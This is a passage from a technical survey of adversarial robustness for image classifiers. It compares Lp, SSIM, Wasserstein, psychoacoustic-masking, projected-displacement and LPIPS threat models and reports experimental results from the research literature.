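The robust models agreed with people less often than the ordinary model did in every column. However, there were few images. If 21 digits changed their label at 0.3, 33% is only seven digits. The ordinary model's row is also uncertain, because Jacobsen and colleagues had reported 54% and 0% for an undefended model in the first two columns.

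Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence with a series of models trained with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the model agreed with people about the altered digits. Even models trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Training at 0.2 gives little protection against ordinary attacks at 0.3 but makes a model more likely to miss a change of label at 0.3, so the excessive invariance extends to larger changes than the robustness does.

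The same problem affects mathematical guarantees. One certified defence came with a proof that it would give at least 87% of MNIST test digits their original label under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but it covers images whose original label is no longer right. On the 100 automated attacks at that budget, the defence gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits redrawn by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

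Tramèr and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by slightly rotating and shifting the training digits before adding the L∞ change, which makes it harder for a model to rely on a clue like b in the toy problem. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary model.

### Does this happen beyond handwritten digits?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training against an Lp ball will make classifiers ignore meaningful changes once researchers can train models to withstand larger changes. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change of L2 length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. A model that ignores every change of length 19 must also ignore the pineapple, and the same holds for any photograph of a small object. But 19 is about six times the usual L2 budget for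 attacks on such photographs, so the example illustrates a risk rather than the behavior of current models.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged some attacked CIFAR-10 thumbnails invalid. For about 280 of these, most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the classifier. A model could score 100% on this benchmark only by giving all 280 their original labels, against the judgement of most viewers. The benchmark's L∞ ball of radius 8/255 thus seems to cross the true class boundary for at least 3% of test images. Fort reports that successful attacks on a CIFAR-100 classifier at this budget also changed what people saw "not infrequently", but gives no rate.

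On those 280 images the classifier changed its answer just as people did, so this does not show that it had become too invariant. Any invariance errors would be among the 7,371 attacked images for which it gave the expected label, and nobody checked those. The attacks were also designed to change the model's answer, so they were unlikely to produce images for which only the human answer changes.

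Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from many training runs to predict that adversarial training's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They attribute the ceiling to invalid images, because they estimate that human accuracy is also about 90%. Both estimates are rough, so the match could be partly coincidence. In preliminary tests, they found that the attacks used during training can also produce invalid images, which would mean the model is learning some wrong labels.

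### Training against several threat models at once

L∞ training gives little protection against rotations, so an obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of perturbation. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compared two ways to do this. Both run one attack from every threat model on each training image. The "avg" strategy trains on all the attacked versions, and the "max" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss.

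The table compares union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack, with the accuracy of specialist models, each trained and tested on one threat model. If there were no tradeoff, and the specialists' failures overlapped as much as possible, a single model's union accuracy could match the accuracy of the weakest specialist. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* describes the opposite extreme for two norms, in which a model misclassifies every image under exactly one of them and union accuracy is zero.

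| Threat models | Specialists | Union accuracy, "max" strategy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: L∞ 0.3, L1 10, L2 2 | 91.1%, 78.5%, 71.8% | 52.4% |
| MNIST: L∞ 0.3, rotations and shifts | 91.4%, 94.6% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10: L∞ 4/255, L1 7.8 | 71.0%, 66.2% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10: L∞ 4/255, rotations and shifts | 71.0%, 82.5% | 65.7% |

The combined model usually falls five to eight points short of the weakest specialist, but its union accuracy is still far higher than that of a specialist alone. The L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model had a union accuracy of only 8.7% when rotations and shifts were included.

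The gap in the first row is much larger because the MNIST model learned to discard any pixel value below a threshold. This defeats small L∞ changes, but it also removes the gradient that L1 and L2 attacks need. These attacks therefore failed during training, and the model learned nothing from them. Attacks that do not use gradients then broke it easily.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that a tradeoff between robustness to L∞ and L1 changes is unavoidable for a simple kind of artificial data. Each input has one strong feature and many faint ones, all related to the label. A small L∞ change can reverse every faint feature at once, while an L1 change can concentrate on the strong one. A classifier has to rely on either the strong feature or the faint ones, and no classifier's average accuracy under the two attacks can beat random guessing. The tradeoff is much milder on real images.

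The compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of threat models, because each needs its own attack on every image. A classifier trained against two threat models can also be weaker against attacks that combine them. When an attacker combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller L∞ change, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Adding threat models can only enlarge the set of allowed images, so if the L∞ ball around an image of a 3 already contains an image of a 5, the union of the threat models does too.

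### Does robustness carry over to other changes?

A defender cannot train on an attack that nobody has thought of, so it matters whether robustness to one kind of change helps against others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack: L∞, L2, L1, changes to the data of a JPEG-compressed image, and elastic warping (similar to stAdv). They tested every model against every attack at a range of sizes.

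Training against strong warping made models better at resisting it but worse at resisting all other attacks. L2 training did slightly worse than L∞ training against L∞ attacks but better against all the others. Testing a range of perturbation sizes was important because a single badly chosen size can make robustness appear to transfer when it doesn't.

The same group then built a benchmark for attacks that a model has not seen in training. In Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the unseen attacks are L1, JPEG and warping, plus fog, snow and a striped noise pattern that the attacker adjusts to cause errors. For each attack, the score is

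100 × (the model's accuracy, summed over six sizes) / (the best accuracy from training on that attack, summed over the same sizes).

The unforeseen score in the table is the average over the six attacks. L∞ budgets are in steps out of 255, and the L2 budget is for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | L∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
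| L∞, budget 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Up to a budget of 4, L∞ training helps against attacks the model has never seen. Beyond 8, the L∞ score at first keeps rising while the unforeseen score falls. Lower accuracy on unaltered images may explain part of that fall, but not all of it. A model trained with twice the L2 budget shown here had an accuracy of only 68.3% on unaltered images, yet its unforeseen score was still 50.5. On L∞ results alone, the model trained at 16 would look better than the one trained at 4. Perceptual adversarial training, which replaces the Lp ball with a limit on LPIPS, is another attempt to cover unforeseen attacks.

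### Which images does a network accept as a cat?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample from it, they start with random noise rather than a photograph and follow the gradient until the probability exceeds 0.9.

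They then estimated how many independent directions the samples spread out in. Let λ₁ to λ_D be the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions, where D is the number of values in an image. The measure, called the participation ratio, is

d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

This measure equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and D, the number of dimensions, if the variation is equal in every direction. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Nearly all the network's samples looked like noise to people.

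This suggests a geometric reason why adversarial examples exist. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to any given image, so a small step is enough to reach it. If so, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and it also held on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In one of them, with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest ratios (80 to 140) produced some samples that people could recognise as a horse, a dog and a deer.

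The human side of the comparison is less direct, because Salvatore and colleagues used the photographs in the dataset rather than asking people which images they would accept as a cat. People also recognise cats in drawings and in blurred or noisy pictures, so the full set of images they would accept is larger. That probably doesn't close a gap of 3,060 to 10, but it makes the remaining gap of 250 to 10 harder to interpret. The threshold of 0.9 also complicates the comparison, because robust networks typically give a probability of only 60% to 70% to test images they classify correctly, so the images that pass are unusually clear-cut for them.

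### Large changes that leave the answer the same

An attack can also make an image unrecognisable while the network keeps its original answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) requires the changed image to be at least, rather than at most, a given L2 distance from the original. The attack takes gradient steps that make the network more confident in the correct label, and moves the image away from the original whenever it comes closer than that distance.

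Five people labelled CIFAR-10 images made this way, with "cannot tell" as one of the options. The network's accuracy was 100% throughout.

| L2 distance | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy, attacked images | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People's accuracy, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

Each percentage for attacked images at a distance above zero comes from only 12 to 23 judgements, so it is imprecise, but the overall drop is clear. The attacked images were about as hard to recognise as images with the same amount of random noise, but the network was notably certain about the attacked ones. The attack fills the image with patterns that support the original label, so it would be misleading to say that the network ignores the change.

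Adversarial training did not help. A model with 45% robust accuracy against PGD still kept its answer on every image at the largest distance. This is not surprising, since that distance, 16, is 32 times the usual L2 budget. Borji also reports no correlation between ordinary robustness and resistance to this attack, but the attack succeeded almost every time against every defence, so resistance hardly varied enough to correlate with anything. At the largest distance, people chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time, so most of these images don't meet the definition of Tramèr and colleagues, which requires people to see a different object.

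### What Lp training does fix

Most of the errors that Lp training targets are real errors. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests on CIFAR-10, ordinary models classified none of the images attacked at 4/255 correctly, while the L∞-trained model classified 71% correctly. At 8/255, 2,629 attacked images fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best classifier. People could still recognise 1,902 of them, so those were real errors, and the other 727 were invalid images.

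Lp training may even reduce some kinds of excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that robust models make it hard to find two images that look different to people but produce nearly the same values in the network's last layer. Such pairs are easy to construct for ordinary networks, as the network that runs backwards showed. So Lp training can improve a model's internal description of images while making its final answer too stable near the original image.

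Jacobsen and colleagues exploit that stability in their attacks, but they still call Lp robustness a useful benchmark task. They advise researchers to choose the budget carefully and doubt that one budget can suit a whole dataset, because some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others.

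## What happens when a hand-designed measure replaces Lp distance?

Lp distance compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same place in the other image, so researchers have tried formulas that also take the surrounding pixels into account. The best known is SSIM (structural similarity), which Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and colleagues introduced in 2004. It slides a small window over both images, scores how well the contents match at each position, and averages the scores.

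For one window, let μ and μ′ be the average pixel values in the original and the changed image, and let σ and σ′ be their standard deviations. Let cov be their covariance, which is positive when the pixels that are brighter than average in one image also tend to be brighter in the other. SSIM multiplies three terms:

brightness = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)
contrast = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)
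pattern = (cov + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)

Each term is 1 for a perfect match, and the small constants prevent division by zero. With the usual choice of C₃ = C₂/2, the contrast and pattern terms combine into (2cov + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂). For pixel values from 0 to 1, C₁ is 0.0001 and C₂ is 0.0009.

For a patch with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, adding 0.05 to every pixel changes only the brightness term, and the score is 0.5501/0.5526, or about 0.995. Independent noise with a root-mean-square size of 0.05 doesn't change the average or the covariance but raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.0125, so the score is 0.0209/0.0234, or about 0.89. SSIM therefore distinguishes two changes that have the same L2 length.

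SSIM also accounts for texture. Noise that randomly moves each pixel up or down by 8/255 scores 0.96 on this patch but only 0.48 on a flat grey one. This fits Wang and Bovik's observation that noise is far more visible on smooth skin than in textured areas.

But the formula overstates changes to dark areas. Brightening a flat grey patch from 0.5 by 8/255 gives a score of 0.998, while brightening a black patch by the same amount gives 0.09. In the perceptual colour space CIELAB, the change to the black patch is smaller, at 2.2 steps of lightness compared with 3.1 for the grey patch.

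### Making two measures disagree

Scoring random distortions is a slow way to find such errors, because most measures agree on most images. Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli's maximum differentiation method (2008) searches for the images on which two measures disagree most. To test L2 distance against SSIM, it works as follows:

1. Start with a distorted copy of a photograph and note its L2 distance from the original.
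2. Change the copy in small steps that raise its SSIM, correcting each step so that the L2 distance stays fixed. Stop when the score can't rise further.
3. Go back to the starting copy and lower its SSIM in the same way.
4. Show people the two results. If one looks clearly worse, L2 distance has missed something that people see.
5. Swap the measures, so that SSIM stays fixed while L2 distance goes to its extremes.

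If viewers can easily rank the two images in a pair, the pair is a counterexample to the fixed measure. The method works even if neither measure is right. Sharif and colleagues used the same idea in their L2 study, where people misread low-SSIM images far more often than high-SSIM images at the same L2 distance. This is evidence against L2 distance, but it doesn't test SSIM, which would require images with equal SSIM scores.

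### Attacks that use SSIM

A defender can replace the Lp ball with a minimum SSIM. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) does this with a perceptual adversarial similarity score, PASS. To handle rotations and shifts, PASS first finds the change of viewpoint that best aligns the altered image with the original, then computes SSIM. An altered image counts as adversarial only if the model misclassifies it and its PASS is above a threshold τ. The aim is for the image to be a plausible view of the same thing, even if a viewer could tell it from the original.

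The threshold, τ, rules out some attacks that would otherwise count as successes. The fast gradient sign method made GoogLeNet label a goldfish a starfish, but Rozsa and colleagues counted the attack as a failure because its PASS was below the threshold. They say that τ may vary with the network and the dataset. *Facial Attributes* (2018) sets τ to 0.95 for pictures of faces.

PASS filters finished images. Building an SSIM limit into the attack itself is harder, because there is no simple way to move an image to the nearest one with an acceptable SSIM. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) sets separate limits on the brightness term and the combined contrast and pattern term, because each is easier to handle alone. The attack simultaneously adjusts the image and the penalties for breaking these limits, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

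One test on MNIST used a network trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. PGD within that limit succeeded on 7% of images, while the SSIM attack succeeded on nearly all of them. So did the elastic net attack, an older method that penalises L1 and L2 distance. Neither of these two attacks has an L∞ limit, so their success doesn't show that the training failed to protect against the changes it was designed for. The images are more informative than the success rates. In one example, both attacks changed an image of a 3 by an L2 distance of about 2.7, and their L1 and L∞ distances were also nearly equal. The elastic net version scored 0.39 on SSIM and was almost unrecognisable. The SSIM attack started from that version and improved its score to 0.58, which made the 3 easy to read.

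*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) simplifies the problem further, to a convex one with one linear and one quadratic constraint. In a convex problem, a search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. In one example, the contrast and pattern limit mattered about 145 times as much as the brightness limit.

Hameed and György's constraints compute the averages and covariance over the whole image instead of a small window. This makes a limit on the combined contrast and pattern term equivalent to an L2 ball. Once the average is subtracted from both images, requiring this term to be at least ζ confines the changed image to a ball centered on the original with its contrast raised by a factor of 1/ζ. The ball's radius grows with the contrast of the original image. Each image therefore gets its own L2 limit, which is useful,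 but noise on a smooth cheek counts as much as the same noise in the hair.

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, keep the windows and give up the strict limit. Their method runs ten existing attacks, including PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, and blends the results in a weighted average. It passes the blend to a second stage that does the same, and usually to a third. It learns the weights by minimising

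1.3 × (the model's confidence in the correct label) + (1 − SSIM).

On a CIFAR-10 classifier from Bartoldson and colleagues, DASH succeeded 97.6% of the time with an average SSIM of 0.939. Carlini and Wagner's attack alone succeeded 97.3% of the time with an SSIM of 0.953, so a well-tuned L2 attack did slightly better on SSIM, the measure that DASH optimises. DASH's advantage was that its images were more robust to processing. After JPEG compression, they still fooled the classifier 97.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for Carlini and Wagner's.

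Some of that strength probably comes from larger changes. The L∞ attacks in the blend have a budget of 7/255, but each stage starts from the previous stage's output. Unless something limits the total change, three stages could move a pixel value by 21/255. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, going from one stage to two raised the average success rate from 52% to 99% and lowered the SSIM from 0.985 to 0.946. Nafi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot clip an image to an exact SSIM. A benchmark built this way would therefore have to compare attacks on both success rate and SSIM, whereas an Lp benchmark fixes the distance budget and compares success rates.

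### A face swap that scores 0.95

Even a perfectly enforced SSIM limit would let in the wrong images. Sharif and colleagues calculated the score for several pairs:

| Change | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Thumbnail of a horse, slightly rotated and shifted | 0.36 |
| One animal replaced by another | 0.89 |
| The same animal picture with uniform noise | 0.77 |
| The face of one actor replaced by another's | 0.95 |
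| The same portrait with uniform noise | 0.87 |

No SSIM threshold can accept the noisy portrait and reject the face swap. A high SSIM is neither necessary for two pictures to look alike, as the horse shows, nor sufficient, as the face swap shows. SSIM is an average over the whole image, so a small region can change completely and lower the score only slightly. If the windows on the face make up a tenth of the picture and score 0.5 while the rest score 1, the average is 0.95, which is the threshold that *Facial Attributes* uses. The alignment step in PASS should raise the horse's score, but it doesn't solve the problem with the face swap.

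The stripes from the discussion of shifts are an extreme case. A one-pixel shift leaves the average and contrast in each window unchanged but swaps bright and dark, so the covariance is negative and the score is close to −1, the lowest possible.

### Measuring how far brightness has to move

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, treats an image as piles of sand, one per pixel, with the height of each pile given by the pixel's value. The distance between two images is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, used it to define a threat model. They first scale both images so that their values add up to 1. If Π_ij is the amount that moves from pixel i to pixel j and C_ij is the distance between those pixels, then

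W(x, x′) = the smallest possible Σ Π_ij C_ij,

where the amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its value in x, and the amounts arriving must add up to its value in x′.

When the stripes shift by one pixel, all the brightness moves one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. It is also 1 for wider stripes if no brightness leaves the frame, whereas the L2 distance depends heavily on the stripes' width. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the shift of CIFAR-10 images from 5% to 10% of their width doubled the average Wasserstein distance from 1.0 to 2.0, but raised the L2 distance by only half. However, fading a picture that is white on the left and black on the right towards an even grey is a small change in L∞ but a large one in Wasserstein distance, because brightness has to cross the image.

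To run PGD, Wong and colleagues needed a projection onto the Wasserstein ball. Clipping is not enough here, because the attack has to find a whole transport plan, a table with a row for each source pixel and a column for each destination. For one colour channel of a 32×32 image, the table has about a million entries. They made the problem manageable by adding a term that favours plans with many small movements. The best plan then has a simple form, which the projected Sinkhorn algorithm reaches by repeating three steps:

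1. Rescale the rows so that each pixel sends out exactly the brightness it holds.
2. Rescale the columns so that the result is close to the image that the gradient step produced.
3. Adjust the penalty on long movements until the total cost meets the budget.

They also let brightness move only within a 5×5 neighbourhood, so the computation grows linearly with the number of pixels rather than quadratically.

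The attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% with a budget of 0.1, enough to move a tenth of an image's brightness by one pixel. A classifier with certified protection against L∞ changes of 2/255 dropped only from 66% to 61%. Adversarial training with the attack gave 76% accuracy under attack and 80.7% on unaltered images.

Shifting the whole picture by one pixel would take ten times that budget, although such shifts are the main argument for the measure. The budget still allows some quite harsh changes. In a 32×32 image, an average pixel holds about a thousandth of the total brightness, so an attacker could move all the brightness from about a hundred pixels into their neighbours.

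This freedom also makes the many certification methods that carry a range of possible values for each pixel through the network fail. Filling or emptying a single pixel adds so little to the measured distance that nearly every range runs from the minimum to the maximum, and the methods can prove nothing.

### Corrections to the Wasserstein attacks

Because of the scaling step, dividing every value in an image by 30 gives a Wasserstein distance of zero from the original. Hu and colleagues dimmed MNIST digits in this way and made Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained model misclassify 86% of them. They therefore require total brightness to stay fixed. This excludes the dimming attack from the threat model, but it also excludes every other change in overall brightness, including a rise of 1/255 that nobody would see.

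Hu and colleagues found another problem with the attack, which clipped pixel values to keep them between 0 and 1. Clipping discards brightness and can push the image out of the ball. The original attack rarely exceeded its budget because it often used less than half of it, but stronger attacks with the same clipping exceeded the budget by 50% on average. Hu and colleagues built the pixel range into the projection and also changed the gradient step. At one budget, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had 82% accuracy under the original attack and 20% under theirs.

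Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced the original attack's weakness to its approximate projection. In one test, a correct projection should have ended at a distance of 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn stopped between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on its settings. Their exact method searches for a single number, the penalty for moving brightness, by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. At a budget of 0.005, this method reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.4%, while the best version of the old attack reduced it only to 65.6%. The exact method was also several times faster per iteration on thumbnails, and efficient enough for the first Wasserstein attacks on ImageNet.

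The exact projection also changed what the attacks looked like. Wong and colleagues had noticed that their changes followed the shapes in the picture, and they attributed this to the Wasserstein distance. Wu and colleagues could reproduce the effect only by strengthening the term that favours many small movements. When this term was weak, the attack moved just a few pixels.

Adversarial training improved with the stronger attacks. At the same budget of 0.005, Wu and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 41.2% to 56.8%. Little of this protection seems to carry over to the changes that motivated the measure. Hu and colleagues compared their own Wasserstein-trained models with ordinary ones:

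| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Ordinary model | Wasserstein-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shifted by 10% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Rotated by 10° | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Rotated by 20° | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Slightly blurred | 35.1% | 69.5% |

Blur was the only clear success. On MNIST, the trained model did worse than the ordinary one on nearly every change. Hu and colleagues suggest that the training budgets were too small, and that the ball contains too many disorderly movements besides the smooth ones that a shift or rotation produces. They considered limiting how much the movements may vary across the image, much as stAdv does with its smoothness penalty, but this constraint is not convex and does not fit their algorithm.

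*Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) offers the first certified defence designed for this threat model. It describes a change by the amounts of brightness that move rather than the resulting pixel values. The size of the change is then an L1 distance, for which guarantees based on random noise already exist. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) tested this kind of smoothing on signals such as sensor readings. The smoothing helped a little against the smallest attacks but gave no reasonable defence at a budget of about 0.06.

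### Hiding one sound behind another

Sound has a better-tested perceptual model. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. Audio engineers have measured it in listening tests for decades, and formats such as MP3 use it to determine what to discard. A program can calculate a masking threshold for each frequency in each short stretch of a recording. An added sound below that threshold should go unheard.

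Yao Qin, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2019) used these thresholds to attack a speech recogniser. Their attack first finds a quiet addition that makes the system transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choice, under an ordinary L∞ limit. It then reshapes the addition by penalising

Σ max(p(k) − θ(k), 0),

where p(k) is the power of the addition at frequency k and θ(k) is the masking threshold there. Sound below the threshold costs nothing, so the attack can put more energy where the speech is loud. It kept a 100% success rate, and a study with human listeners supported the claim that people could barely hear the change.

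The threshold comes from the original recording alone, so the program needs to calculate it only once. But the penalty replaces a strict budget, as SSIM does in DASH, so the attack must again balance fooling the model against staying hidden.

Like Lp distance, a masking model can also treat an imperceptible shift as a large change. The audio counterpart of the shifted stripes is a 500-hertz tone delayed by a thousandth of a second, which puts its peaks where its troughs were. The difference between the two recordings has twice the amplitude of the tone, far above any masking threshold, yet no listener would notice the delay. The model fails here because it predicts whether people will hear an added sound, not whether they will notice the same sound arriving slightly later.

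### Measuring movement towards another class

All of these measures are meant to capture what people can see or hear. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes projected displacement, which measures how far a change moves an image towards a different class, regardless of how large the change is overall.

A direction is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. For each unsafe direction, the measure divides the distance a change moves the image in that direction by the distance at which the label changes. The threat of the change is the largest of these ratios. In this exact version, a threat of at most 1 guarantees that the label stays the same.

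Nobody knows where the true labels of photographs change, so the practical version uses training images. For an image x and a training image z of another class, it assumes that the label changes halfway between them. The threat of a change δ is then

the largest value, over all z, of 2 ⟨δ, z − x⟩ / ‖z − x‖²,

or 0 if every value is negative. The angle brackets mean that the program multiplies the two lists value by value and adds up the results. For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 training images from each class, or about 50,000 directions. The same change can be safe for one image and unsafe for another, and adding δ can be harmful where subtracting it is not. No Lp distance makes either distinction.

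Projection is much easier with this measure than with SSIM or Wasserstein distance. Each training image sets a flat boundary that changes can't cross, so the allowed set is convex. The threat also grows in proportion to the change, so an attack can bring any excessive change within the limit by scaling it down. A slower method finds the exact nearest allowed point.

The measure loses the guarantee in exchange, as the toy problem from the discussion of adversarial training shows. There, people judge an image only by its first value, but the second also predicts the label in the training data. Moving the dark image (0.4, 0) to (0.55, 0) makes it bright, yet the practical threat is only 0.06. Moving it to (0.4, 0.7) instead leaves it dark, but the threat is 1.35. The measure has learned the same misleading link as the classifier that uses only the second value. The exact version would flag the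 first change but still reject the second, so passing its test is not necessary for keeping the label.

Muthukumar and colleagues tested the practical version on ImageNet with 150 harmless corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow at five strengths. For harmful changes, they replaced an image with one from another class. Projected displacement gave most of the corruptions a low score and the replacements a high one. It separated the two groups about as well as DreamSim, a learned measure trained on human judgements, while L∞ distance could not separate them. But replacing the photograph is the kind of change the formula is designed to detect. A small, deliberate edit, such as the one Tramèr and colleagues used to turn a goldfinch into a pineapple, would be a harder test.

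They also attacked six robust ImageNet classifiers within an L∞ limit of 16/255, then repeated the test with projected displacement limited to 16/255 as well. Accuracy rose for every model, from 25% to 32% for the best and from 4% to 17% for the weakest. They take this as a sign that the second limit removed unsafe changes. But any extra restriction can only weaken an attack, so accuracy would tend to rise whatever the restriction was. The second limit is also very strict, since it stops an image about 3% of the way to any of the chosen training images.

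Sharif and colleagues point out that if one limit excludes harmless images, adding a second limit still excludes them. The L∞ limit forbids heavy blur and noise, so a test that combines it with projected displacement forbids them too, even though projected displacement was designed to allow them.

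## How does a learned perceptual distance become a threat model?

The designer of a formula like SSIM decides in advance what makes two images similar. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) instead compares the activity that two images produce in a neural network trained to recognize objects in photographs. Images that look alike to people tend to produce similar activity in such a network, so the difference in activity can serve as a distance. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, and other researchers later used it in place of Lp distance in attacks and adversarial training.

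### How LPIPS compares two images

Each layer of an image network divides the picture into a grid and produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every position on the grid. Each number measures how strongly a certain pattern, such as an edge or a texture, appears there. LPIPS compares two images in four steps:

1. Run both images through the same network and record the activations at several layers (five for AlexNet).
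2. At each position, scale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight for its pattern, and add up the squares.
4. Average the results over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

Let a(x) be the scaled list at position p of layer l, N the number of positions in that layer, and w the layer's weights. Then

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ_l (1/N) Σ_p ‖w ⊙ (a(x) − a(x′))‖²,

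where ⊙ means multiplying value by value.

Suppose a layer detects only two patterns, and their activations at some position are 3 and 4. Scaling to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8). If a change to the image doubles both activations, the scaled list stays the same and the distance doesn't grow. If the change swaps them, the list becomes (0.8, 0.6), which adds 0.08 at that position when the weights are 1. LPIPS therefore measures changes in the mix of patterns at a position but not in their overall strength.

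Like Lp distance and SSIM, LPIPS compares matching positions. But each activation it compares depends on a patch of pixels, and the patches are larger in deeper layers, so moving a detail by one pixel should usually have little effect on the deeper activations.

### The human judgements behind LPIPS

To test the measure, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 answers. Some distortions were traditional, such as noise, blur, compression and warping, and others came from neural networks. Other patches came from real image-processing programs, such as those that sharpen video or colour black-and-white pictures.

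People often disagree about such patches, so a measure's score is the average share of people who agree with its choice. If four out of five people prefer one copy, a measure that picks that copy scores 80%. A person who picks it 80% of the time would score only 68% on average (0.8² + 0.2²).

| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| L2 distance | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| Untrained network | 64.3% |
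| AlexNet, all weights equal | 68.9% |
| AlexNet, learned weights | 69.8% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

AlexNet closes about half the gap between L2 and human performance without training on any human judgements. The learned weights improve its performance only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network on the judgements, it agreed with people more often on the kinds of distortion it had trained on, but less often on the output of real programs.

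In a smaller test, people saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. The measures that did well on the first test also did well on this one, with a correlation of 0.93. Neither test included images from an attack or set a threshold below which people see no difference, and both gaps matter if LPIPS is to define a threat model.

### From an ideal distance to a usable one

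*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) first defines an ideal threat model using a distance that nobody can compute. Let d\*(x, x′) be how different two images look to people, and let ε\* be the threshold below which people can't tell them apart, which may vary from image to image. The ideal threat model would allow every image x′ that people can't distinguish from x, which means every x′ with d\*(x, x′) ≤ ε\*.

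Their neural perceptual threat model replaces d\* with LPIPS and ε\* with a fixed budget ε. They set all the weights to 1 and take the square root, which gives

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) is one long list of all the scaled activations, with each layer's values divided by the square root of its number of positions. The allowed set is thus an L2 ball in the space of activations. In pixel space it can have a very irregular shape.

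Their usual budget for testing is 0.5, measured with AlexNet. The squared distance is then 0.25, or 0.05 for each of the five layers if the change is spread evenly, which is equivalent to turning the list of activations at every position by about 13 degrees. The number has no obvious visual meaning, so any budget has to be justified by how people see the changes. In the researchers' own study, LPIPS closely tracked how often people noticed an attack.

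An attacker also has to choose which network to measure the distance with. An *externally bounded* attack uses a separate network, such as AlexNet. A *self-bounded* attack uses the activations of the classifier under attack, which saves computation but gives each classifier its own scale. For example, distances measured with AlexNet tend to be about twice those measured with ResNet-50. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure distance with AlexNet when they compare classifiers.

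A better classifier doesn't necessarily provide a better perceptual distance. Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for recognising objects tended to match human judgements of similarity more closely. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that the correlation can be negative.

### Perceptual projected gradient descent

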